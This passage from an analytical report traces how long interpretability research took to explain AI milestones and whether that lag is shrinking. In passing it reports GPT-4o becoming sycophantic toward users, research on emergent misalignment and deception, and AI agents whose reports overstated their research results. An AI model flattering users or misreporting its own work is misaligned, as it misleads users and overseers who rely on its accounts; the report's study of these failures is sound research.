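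The case for optimism is stronger than it was in 2017, mainly because of the learning-rate result, which engineers can use on large models. But Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that theorems about idealised limits rarely yield predictions testable in real models, and the table above partly supports this. Five promising lines of research also may not converge on one theory. The evidence supports a growing set of useful local theories more strongly than it supports the confident title.

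### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

A month earlier, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) had argued that a full explanation of a language model is impossible. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
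3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists.
4. But expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does.
6. This contradicts the assumption, and the abilities that make language models better than expert systems must be the ones that rules can't capture.

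Step 4 is true of the expert systems people built, but it doesn't follow that every possible set of rules is weaker, including rules that researchers might extract from a trained network. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a small test. No specialist could have dictated the detectors' weights in an interview, yet researchers worked out the rules from the network well enough to build working replacements by hand. Cheng could fairly reply that the replacements were imperfect.

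The second step is doubtful too, because an explanation need not be a list of if-then rules. The modular-addition network uses continuous positions on circles, and a few lines of trigonometry describe it well. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools of human thought, which can only approximate a continuous world. He treats Newtonian mechanics as one such approximation. By that standard, nobody has fully explained a planet's orbit either, so language models are not unusual in lacking a full explanation.

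A weaker version of the argument still holds. A complete description of a language model may have to be too long for anyone to read, and Cheng cites a 2025 proof that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. Lillicrap and Kording had a similar doubt. This is a serious obstacle to a grade 4 account, but not to a theory that predicts only averages. Physicists can likewise predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Cheng also accepts that partial explanations are valuable, so the two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest.

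### Engines, painkillers and intellectual debt

Others have brought up the steam engine since LeCun. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites it as a technology that led to a theory, while Cheng uses it to argue that practice may stay ahead of theory permanently. The dates support the first interpretation, although the theory took a long time to arrive.

| Technology | In use from | Explanation | Lag |
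|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | 112 years |
| Ether as an anaesthetic | 1846 | incomplete | 180 years so far |
| Aspirin | 1899 | Vane, 1971 | 72 years |
| Lithium for mania | 1949 | incomplete | 77 years so far |
| Modafinil, a drug against sleepiness | 1998 (US approval) | incomplete | 28 years so far |

The steam engine is a poor match for a neural network. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down. Its builders could follow every step, because scientists had known about air pressure since the 1640s. They lacked a general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern form, the largest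 possible share of heat that becomes work is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine working between 100 °C and 40 °C can convert at most 16%. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put thermodynamics on its modern footing around 1850. In the terms of this report, people knew how the engine worked long before they had a theory of engines in general. For neural networks both are missing.

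Aspirin is closer to a trained network, because its users knew what it did but not how. Bayer began selling it in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops tissue from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. In 1995 other researchers published a structure showing how aspirin blocks the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. As with AlexNet, the length of the lag depends on what counts as an explanation. It is 72 years to Vane's result and 96 to the structure.

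US regulators require evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but not an explanation of how it works. Modafinil's mechanism is unknown, according to its official information. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, used this drug in a 2019 essay to introduce "intellectual debt", which people take on when they use an answer before they know why it is right. Sometimes they repay the debt by finding the explanation later, as with aspirin. The danger is that unexplained answers can interact. Doctors who know how two drugs work can often predict that they will interact badly. Otherwise someone has to test the combination, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 for ten drugs to 4,950 for 100.

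Zittrain expected machine learning to spread this kind of debt far beyond medicine, with systems that act on each other's outputs. Even simple programs can go wrong this way. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs each based its price for a new copy of a biology book on the other's, which drove the price above a million dollars.

### Is the ignorance unprecedented?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a stronger claim than Zittrain. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls our lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wants interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027.

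Amodei's claim is wrong if it is about the length of the delay. AlexNet is 14 years old, and aspirin went unexplained for five times as long. People have also long relied on things whose inner workings nobody understands, as surgeons have with general anaesthetics since 1846. Amodei partly concedes this in a footnote listing things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, but most of these are not technologies. His own comparison of training to growing a plant suggests a better precedent. Farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without any knowledge of genes, by choosing the results they liked.

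A narrower and more convincing claim is that makers have rarely had so much access to a machine and so little idea of how it worked. Engineers specify all the arithmetic in a neural network and can inspect every number inside it, whereas drugs and crops act through biology that people did not make. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) asks why people call deep learning alchemy but not medicine, which also can't explain how many of its treatments work. Part of his answer is that mature sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell. Vane could look for aspirin's effect in the chemistry of tissue, but someone who wants to explain a chatbot's answer often can't tell in advance whether to look at single neurons, whole layers or the training data.

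The range of uses is also new. A drug trial can test aspirin against fever because doctors know what they want it to do. People can ask a chatbot for almost anything, so no trial can cover everything it will do, and the missing explanation matters more. Nguyen adds that AI developers can repeatedly improve a system directly against a test score, while practical and ethical limits prevent anyone from developing medicines that way. Unexplained abilities can therefore accumulate much faster than unexplained drugs did.

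## What sped up or held back the explanations

Researchers described most of the systems in the table below within four years, but all six step-by-step explanations date from 2021 or later, whether the system was new at the time or already eight years old. Each cell gives the date of the first explanation, with the lag in years in brackets. "None" marks a censored case and is followed by the number of years that had passed by December 2026.

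| Milestone | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grades that rely on a substitute | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Oct 2012 | Nov 2013 (1.1) | June 2018 (5.7) | Jan 2021 (8.3) | 3 | pictures of units doubted, 2018 |
| DQN, Dec 2013 | Feb 2015 (1.2) | Nov 2020 (6.9) | none (13.0) | 2 | saliency claims about similar agents failed tests, 2019 |
| AlphaGo, Jan 2016 | Jan 2019 (3.0) | Mar 2023 (7.2) | none (10.9) | 1, 2 | no |
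| Transformer, June 2017 | June 2017 (0) | May 2019 (1.9) | Dec 2021 (4.5) | 2, 3 | attention as a reason disputed, 2019 |
| AlphaZero in chess, Dec 2017 | Nov 2021 (3.9) | June 2024 (6.5) | none (9.0) | 2 | look-ahead finding qualified, 2025 |
| Sokoban agent, 2019 | 2025 (about 6) | 2025 (about 6) | 2025 (about 6) | 1, 2, 3 (similar agents) | no |
| In-context learning in GPT-3, May 2020 | Dec 2021 (1.6) | Oct 2023 (3.4) | Nov 2026 (6.5) | 1, 2, 3 | role of induction heads corrected, 2025 |
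| Grokking, Jan 2022 | Jan 2022 (0) | Jan 2023 (1.0) | Jan 2023 (1.0) | 2, 3 (similar network) | second algorithm found, 2023 |
| ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | May 2024 (1.5) | May 2024 (1.5) | Mar 2025 (2.3) | 1, 2, 3 | autoencoder features disputed, 2025 |
| Reasoning models, Sept 2024 | Mar 2025 (0.5) | Mar 2025 (0.5) | none (2.2) | 1, 2 | no |
| Emergent misalignment, Feb 2025 | June 2025 (0.3) | June 2025 (0.3) | none (1.8) | none | persona account disputed, 2026 |

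The table has no column for grade 4 because no system's explanation has reached it, though the one for modular addition comes close. Explanations of why training works don't fit these grades. They took 3.3 years for batch normalisation, 4.5 for diffusion models and 10.6 for stable deep Q-learning. Generalisation is still unexplained more than 14 years after AlexNet.

The cluster of grade 3 dates suggests that something changed across the whole field around 2020. Six possible causes are access to weights, ready-made tools, small tasks, the use of interventions, practical need, and money. Each fits some cases but not others.

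### Access to the weights

Reasoning models are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how access to a model's weights affects the speed of explanation. OpenAI kept o1's weights secret. DeepSeek released R1's weights four months later, and within another two months outsiders had causal evidence from a small model trained to imitate R1. Secrecy has held back research on AlphaGo for longer, since nobody outside DeepMind can study the 2016 network.

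But access alone did little to speed up explanations in Go. Anyone could download Leela Zero, yet the first causal study of it appeared in 2023. Secrecy also adds less to the lag when the company that holds the weights studies them itself, as Anthropic did with Claude. It still makes the result harder for others to trust, because they can't repeat the experiment on the same model.

### Ready-made tools

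OpenAI explained emergent misalignment in four months partly because it already had sparse autoencoders for GPT-4o. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are critics of AI development, describes a smaller case in which existing tools helped. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce had already catalogued which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a Llama model and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When Llama made the mistake, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. Suppressing those activations made Llama answer correctly.

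Researchers can also carry mistakes from one system to the next when they reuse tools. They borrowed saliency maps from image classification to explain Atari agents. Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses based on these maps, and all three failed.

Other tools existed for years before anyone applied them to a particular network. Two groups first applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field. Du used the technique on Leela Zero in 2023. The lack of a tool can account for about four of the seven years between AlphaGo and grade 2 evidence, but not for the last three.

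### Small tasks

Modular addition is the obvious example of how a small task can make a network easier to explain. Another is the tiny symmetry detector of 1986, whose algorithm researchers worked out without today's tools or funding.

Model size seems to matter less than whether researchers would recognise the right explanation if they saw it. DQN's network is small but still has no grade 3 explanation, while OpenAI had causal evidence about misalignment in the much larger GPT-4o within months. Researchers knew trigonometry and could draw a Sokoban plan on the board with arrows, but it is much less clear what a good method for playing Seaquest would look like inside a network.

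### Interventions instead of pictures

The table shows that interventions came late. For AlexNet, more than four and a half years passed between the first pictures of its deeper units and systematic causal evidence about them. The table can't show that interventions speed up explanation, because grades 2 and 3 require them by definition.

Researchers began studying neurons and making saliency maps at about the same time, but the maps attracted more interest. Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that this was because most networks were classifiers, and people naturally ask why a classifier chose a particular label. Questions about what a network had learned in general became more pressing once a single model could do many tasks.

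Interventions have probably done more to expose wrong explanations than to produce right ones quickly. In Leela Zero, patching corrected what pictures of its channels suggested. Researchers worked out the curve circuit largely from weights and pictures, then used interventions to check it. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that many early studies of single neurons in language models already included causal tests. Those studies located concepts but didn't produce circuits.

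### Practical need

Emergent misalignment, an urgent problem for any company that sells a chatbot, has the shortest lag at grade 2. But people often fix an urgent problem without explaining it. KataGo's developers, for example, trained it on ring positions without finding out why it misjudges them.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives another example. GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users. Staff noticed this from its behaviour, looked for the causes informally, and corrected it with further training and a new system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or helped with the fix. Potts, who works on interpretability, calls this his hardest objection to the claim that the field helps with safety.

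The need for explanations is also an argument for public funding. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, asks the US government to fund interpretability research, work with companies on it and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. The memo cites a 2021 warning from a national commission that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems. Since then, companies and governments have adopted many systems that nobody can explain, so the pressure for explanations has been weaker than the commission expected. That pressure may be growing inside the industry, since The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire.

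### How many people work on it?

Before about 2020, hardly anyone specialised in mechanistic interpretability. In a 2025 interview, Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The number of papers has also grown.

For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a program to extract keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The keywords came from the titles and, where available, from lists supplied by each paper's authors.

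| Year | Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

For comparison, about 1,296 papers in 2025 were labelled "large language models". The count for interpretability is probably too low, because much of the work appeared on blogs and company websites. The count probably also overstates the field's growth, because some of the increase comes from relabelling older kinds of work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing existed long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" but is now often counted as part of it.

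Estimates of staff are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical AI safety organisations it lists have about 600 full-time staff. The figure for each organisation is what the author calls an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The ten organisations in the interpretability category have 122 people in total, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire. Each organisation has only one category, so this total excludes Google DeepMind's interpretability team and includes everyone counted at Anthropic, whatever they work on.

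All ten of those organisations date from 2021 or later, which fits the late arrival of grade 3 explanations. But the founding dates exaggerate the contrast with earlier years. The list dates David Bau's university group to 2022, though he had already published *Network Dissection* in 2017.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, which covers sparse autoencoders. These estimates can't be added together because some people appear under more than one heading.

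The most specific figures for interpretability's share of AI work are guesses. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* estimates that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people, and 0.01% as much funding, as the effort to make AI more capable. With 100 to 300 interpretability researchers, that would mean 100,000 to 300,000 people working on capabilities, which requires a broad definition of capability work. Even if the estimate for people is ten times too low, interpretability had only about 1% as many people.

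### What money can buy

Anthropic's work on Claude is the best evidence that money and dedicated teams speed up explanations. The work required access to the model and a staff that could spend years on the method. No outside group has produced anything comparable for a leading commercial model.

The evidence that more money and staff sped up explanations is only slightly stronger than the evidence against it. Du is the only named author of the Leela Zero study, and two people wrote the account of in-context learning that ended the grade 3 lag in November 2026. DeepMind, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, owned DQN and AlphaZero and employed people who could have studied them in depth. But for years it published far more about how to build such systems than about what they had learned.

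Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling a major philanthropic foundation, around 2015, that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. The foundation didn't, though charities linked to effective altruism later gave millions, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. No one knows what a billion dollars would have achieved. In 2015 there were few experienced researchers to hire, and some of the methods they might have scaled up later failed basic tests.

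### Two communities, one subject

The growth after 2020 came partly from a second group of researchers taking up a subject that specialists in natural language processing (NLP) already studied. The NLP specialists had been publishing analyses of what language networks learn since at least 2016. They held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference added a separate track for interpretability in 2020.

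Mechanistic interpretability developed separately, in research on images. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that many machine-learning researchers at the time saw images as the core of the field and language as an application. At one leading conference in 2020, papers citing the main computer-vision conference outnumbered those citing any computational linguistics conference by more than three to one. Chris Olah's group had worked on InceptionV1 at OpenAI. Several members then moved to Anthropic and switched to language models in 2021, but they had little contact with the researchers already working on language.

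The newcomers often came from outside machine learning, drawn by the fear that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would help companies build dangerous systems faster. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the work existed. When it reached academic conferences, they complained that it reinvented their methods, and one of them, Jacob Andreas, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

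The split must have wasted effort, especially because the older group had already learned to distrust some popular methods. By 2019 its members had shown that probes could appear to extract more information from random networks than from trained ones, and had argued at length over attention weights. But the newcomers also made progress. NLP researchers had identified what single attention heads do, and the newcomers' work on induction heads explained how two heads combine. This was the first grade 3 account of a transformer, and the record contains no evidence that the older group was about to produce one.

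Barez and colleagues say these scattered communities are increasingly converging under one name. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to money and student interest, and warned in 2024 that the resources could disappear if safety researchers lost faith in the approach. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from full reverse-engineering.

### Distill and the cost of explaining

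*Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations and interactive diagrams, published much of the early work on image networks. It also published the circuits articles of 2020 and 2021, including the one that ended AlexNet's grade 3 lag. Distill (2018) described its main service as "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts", so that authors could get academic credit for work that didn't look like a normal paper.

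In July 2021 *Distill*'s editors announced a hiatus of a year, possibly longer. They gave burnout among the journal's volunteers as one reason. The volunteers had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early submission, on top of their jobs. The editors also no longer believed in the journal's purpose. They thought that liberal institutions already took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal like *Distill* did not persuade conservative ones. The editors' own articles also caused trouble because critics saw them as self-promotion.

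The hiatus probably had little direct effect on the lags. Five months later, Anthropic published its transformer circuits work on its own website, the kind of self-publication the editors had recommended. The loss may have been greater for people without a large employer, who had relied on the editors for advice and a neutral place to publish. Olah, Cammarata and Greydanus, who co-wrote the announcement, had all worked on explaining networks themselves, and the time they spent on other people's diagrams left them less for their own research.

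*Distill* was partly an attempt to solve a problem of prestige. Bau notes that computer scientists expected to understand a program by writing it, so open-ended exploration of a finished program was foreign to them. Potts reports that colleagues still react to interpretability with scepticism or even dismissal. Some see AI as engineering, where only results count. Others object that interpretability has not improved any models. Potts considers this unfair, citing Zeiler and Fergus's better ImageNet classifier and newer network designs that came out of research on induction heads.

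### Moving on too soon

Researchers also moved on from systems, such as DQN, before anyone had explained them. Something similar happened when they moved from images to language in 2021, soon after Olah and Cammarata had published their interpretation of InceptionV1's car and dog neurons. Cammarata did not withdraw that interpretation until October 2026.

An accepted explanation can delay a better one, as happened with batch normalisation. Researchers already had the tools in 2015 to run the experiment that later refuted the first account, but few had a reason to run it because they believed they had the answer. Overconfidence doesn't always stop research, though. While many people credited induction heads with in-context learning, Todd and colleagues were already finding the attention heads that matter more for it.

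Outsiders are easier to mislead than specialists. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the White House, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted as much, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* There is no sign that the claim slowed research, but legislators who believed it would have had less reason to fund more research.

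### Causes that changed together

DQN was small and easy to retrain but was still not explained quickly, so small size and access are not enough, even together. Ownership by a rich company is not enough either, as DeepMind's record with its own game-playing systems shows.

Tools, specialists and money all increased from about 2020 onwards, so their effects on the lag can't be separated. Research on emergent misalignment had all three, and nobody can tell from that one case which of them cut the lag to four months.

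The choice of cases also probably makes the link between small tasks and short lags look stronger than it is. AlexNet and AlphaGo are in the table because they were famous, but modular addition and the Sokoban agent are there largely because someone explained them. Nobody keeps a list of the small tasks that researchers tried to explain and gave up on.

A researcher could test, at fairly low cost, whether neglect caused most of the 13-year lag by retraining the 2013 DQN and spending a year studying it with the methods that worked on the Sokoban agent. If this produced a step-by-step account of how the network plays Breakout, neglect would explain most of the lag. If a serious attempt failed, the difficulty would lie in the network or the game, and more people and money in 2015 might not have made much difference.

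## Is the lag shrinking, and can it be forecast?

A shorter lag would not necessarily mean that people understand more of the AI they use, because the lag at grade 3 can fall while the explained share of a current system's behaviour also falls.

Suppose that the number of things the best models can do grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that researchers explain each of them exactly $L$ years after it first appears. The behaviours they can explain today are those that existed $L$ years ago, so the explained share is

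$$g^{-L}$$

If abilities double every year and the lag is four years, researchers can explain 1/16 of current abilities, or about 6%. If the lag falls to three years but abilities start to grow fourfold each year, the share drops to 1/64 after a few years, or less than 2%. So researchers can understand less of the current model even when the lag shrinks. To get back to 1/16, they would have to cut the lag to two years.

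### How much of a model has anyone explained?

Nobody knows the real value of $g$, and estimates of the explained share vary enormously because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, if it has a billion | 3% | Amodei |
| Performance left when GPT-4's activations pass through OpenAI's autoencoder | 10% | Bushnaq |
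| Prompts for which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% | Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues |
| Neuron poles with one main job in Qwen3-32B | about 90% | Cammarata |

The first figure is probably too high, because Amodei thinks even a small model may contain more than a billion concepts. Bushnaq's figure, measured in training computation, is the best result he knew of.

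*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, gives a much lower figure. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can think of. One strict test replaces a model's real activations with ones simulated from the written explanations, and checks whether the model still performs as well. He sees the zero scores as a reason to use weaker tests for now and make them harder over time. Making the tests harder creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a harder test can look less impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

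None of these figures shows a trend. For that, someone would have to repeat the same measurement on one generation of models after another.

### A plot that slopes down by itself

Among milestones with a grade 3 explanation, the lag seems to be falling quickly from earlier to later ones. It was 8.3 years for AlexNet, 6.5 for in-context learning and 2.3 for ChatGPT.

Much of that slope would appear even if lags weren't getting shorter, because the plot includes only milestones that researchers had explained by December 2026. A milestone from 2012 can appear with any lag up to 14 years, but one from 2024 can appear only if its lag is less than three years. If a 2024 milestone is going to take ten years to explain, it isn't on the plot yet.

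To see how strong the effect is, suppose that every milestone has the same constant chance of being explained in any year, and that the average wait is ten years. If $r$ is the yearly rate (here 0.1) and $w$ the number of years since the milestone, the average lag among milestones with an explanation is

$$\frac{1}{r} - \frac{w}{e^{rw}-1}$$

| Date of milestone | Share with an explanation by December 2026 | Their average lag |
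|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 75% | 5.4 years |
| December 2017 | 59% | 3.8 years |
| December 2022 | 33% | 1.9 years |
| December 2024 | 18% | 1.0 year |

The average lag appears to fall by four fifths, although the true average is ten years in every row. Statisticians call this problem truncation. The remedy is to include the censored cases, which are the milestones that have not yet been explained.

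### Eleven cases and one rate

The simplest estimate that uses censored cases assumes a constant rate and divides the number of explanations by the total number of years that all the milestones have waited:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\text{explanations}}{\text{total years of waiting}}$$

Six of the 11 milestones compared in the previous section have a grade 3 explanation, and their lags total 28.6 years. The other five (DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaZero in chess, reasoning models and emergent misalignment) don't have one yet, and their lags total 36.9 years so far.

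| Cases included | Explanations | Years of waiting | Rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with an explanation | 6 | 28.6 | 0.21 | 4.8 years |
| All 11 | 6 | 65.5 | 0.09 | 10.9 years |
| All 11, stricter standard | 3 | 78.1 | 0.04 | 26 years |

Leaving out the censored cases therefore cuts the estimated wait by more than half. The last row uses the stricter standard, which requires an explanation to cover the behaviour that made the system notable. The curve circuit, the induction head and two-digit addition don't meet that standard, so AlexNet, the transformer and ChatGPT count as unexplained again.

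Six explanations are too few for a precise estimate of the average wait. By the usual calculation for rare events, a count of six is compatible with an expected number from 2.2 to 13.1. Dividing 65.5 years by these numbers gives an average wait of 5 to 30 years. For the stricter standard, the range is 9 to 126 years. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the cases, especially modular addition and the Sokoban agent, are not a random sample.

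### Did the rate change?

There is weak evidence that newer systems get explained sooner. Researchers explained two of the five milestones from 2012 to 2017 over a combined 45.7 years of waiting, and four of the six from 2019 onwards over 19.8 years, a rate almost five times as high. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 7% of the time. Without modular addition and the Sokoban agent, that probability rises to 21%.

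Another way is to split the years of waiting, across all milestones, by calendar date. The waits add up to about 29 years before 2021, with no grade 3 explanations, and about 36 years since then, with six. If the rate had been constant, the chance of all six falling in the later period would have been about 3%, or 8% without the same two cases.

The second comparison is more persuasive, and it fits the growth in tools, specialists and money after 2020. But 2021 was chosen as the dividing line after looking at the dates, which weakens the comparison. The rate also can't be quite constant, because a new system may need some years of study before anyone can explain it, and many of the years before 2021 fell in that early period.

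If the rate since 2021 continued, the average wait would be about six years. That is shorter than 10.9 years but much longer than the lags for the two newest milestones with a grade 3 explanation, grokking (1.0 years) and ChatGPT (2.3 years).

### Faster tools and faster models

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand may widen. Their warning is about the share, where the case for pessimism is strongest. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, AI will fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams, including work on AI itself. That would raise $g$ in the formula above. The company is preparing policy proposals on the pace of development because safety measures may not keep up.

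The lag could also grow. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have turned away from reverse-engineering whole models, so fewer people are working towards the explanations that would end the lag. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in September that leading AI developers admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them.

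But methods have improved. Leo Gao compares the circuit for "Mary and John", which has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, with circuits his team found in sparse models in 2025. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. He concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, but he guesses the technique could be extended to existing ones. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already mostly understandable, researchers could skip the untangling.

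Eric Ho, the head of Goodfire, expects the tools to improve along with the models. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an investor asked him whether understanding ever larger models was a Sisyphean task. Ho replied that Goodfire uses one language model to describe the features of another, so better models produce better descriptions, and that the method had worked on R1, which has 671 billion weights. This is a good reason to expect short lags at grade 1, but descriptions alone don't show how features combine to produce an answer.

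### Can AI agents do the explaining?

Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. If there are only a million, and each takes a person three hours to read, reading them all would take 3 million hours, or about 1,500 working years. To explain a substantially larger share of them, researchers would have to automate the work.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tested whether a program can learn to find circuits. Khadka treated GPT-2 small as 158 parts with about 32,000 connections. For each behaviour, a standard method first picked the 3,000 connections that seemed most important. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, then removed as many of these as it could while keeping the model's predictions about the same. The faithfulness of what remained is

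$$f = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{cut}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the full model's, and $D_{\text{cut}}$ is the same distance with every connection cut. If $D_{\text{cut}}$ is 4 and $D$ is 0.2, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95.

Khadka trained the network on variants of three tasks, including "Mary and John", and then tested it on seven new behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Earlier researchers had identified 44 parts responsible for six of these behaviours, and the circuits included 42 of them without any further training. Removing a circuit from the model destroyed the behaviour, and a random set of as many connections did not reproduce it. After brief extra training, the seven circuits had between 290 and 700 connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.89.

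This is progress because older automated methods have to start again for every behaviour. But those methods still find smaller circuits with less compute, and nearly all the test cases were ones people had already solved in a 2019 model. Khadka also automated only the search, so someone still has to work out what several hundred connections compute. The result is therefore grade 2 evidence.

Two broader tests of AI agents as researchers had different results. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models the less well-defined task of finding a training method that matched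 a recent human invention they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both models' reports overstated the results.

The results are compatible. In Chen's experiment each failure had a score, so an agent could try many methods and keep the ones that worked. Finding a circuit is similar, since faithfulness is a number that a computer can raise. Deciding what the circuit does is closer to Epoch AI's task, where an agent that overstates its results would be a serious problem. Even without AI help, people have already come up with convincing but false explanations of Atari agents.

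Agents are therefore likely to shorten the lag at grades 1 and 2 first, where it is already only months for the newest cases. Their effect on grade 3 depends on whether they can also devise tests that would expose a wrong explanation, which neither study tested. Agents that speed up interpretability will presumably also speed up the development of new models, so the explained share could fall even if the lag shrinks a lot.

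### What the experts expect

Amodei's 2027 date comes from an essay of 24 April 2025, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). It is the company's target for when interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". His own forecast is later. He would "bet strongly" on having a reliable "MRI for AI", a check-up that finds a wide range of faults even in very advanced models, within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both dates are right, AI that capable will arrive at least two years before anyone can examine it properly.

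Anthropic has until the end of 2027 to meet the goal if "by 2027" includes that year, and less than four weeks if it doesn't. It has published nothing to show that it has met the goal. It has made progress, though. Interpretability is now an important part of its alignment assessments and provides evidence in all its recent system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. But a system card can list only the problems that the tools found, and scoring the goal would require knowing how many problems there were in total.

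The new priorities of Lindsey's team at Anthropic improve the chances of meeting the 2027 goal but do little to shorten the lag at grade 3, because people can detect a problem without knowing how the model produces it.

The Federation of American Scientists memo also gives a figure of five to ten years and attributes it to AI companies in general. Its only source for the figure is Amodei's essay, so it is not an independent forecast.

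Ho made a bolder forecast. When the podcast host asked whether and when people would confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, he predicted that in 2028 "we're gonna figure it all out", though he thought this might need a new idea of what a network's basic units are. A few minutes earlier, he had joked that he would look back in 2035 and see how wrong his predictions were. It's also unclear which network he meant, which matters because researchers come close to understanding a network that only adds numbers but are nowhere near understanding Claude. Ho's and Amodei's forecasts aren't independent either, since both run companies that hope to profit from interpretability and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

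Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, doesn't expect researchers to fully understand AI models. According to Wiblin's summary of their July 2025 interview, Nanda once saw a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. He thinks models are too complex and messy for guarantees, and someone who understood 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%. But identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would still help people test and monitor it.

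One reader replied to Leo Gao's essay that people cannot be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, because they would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes it. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. If it is, Ho's forecast will fail no matter how many individual behaviours researchers explain by 2028.

### What the betting markets show

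On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet, as a percentage, shows how likely the traders think the event is. The site's best-known question on interpretability is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency…*, which falls due at the end of this month. The question is whether anyone will have found, inside a language model, a useful pattern whose meaning was unknown to AI and cognitive science in 2006.

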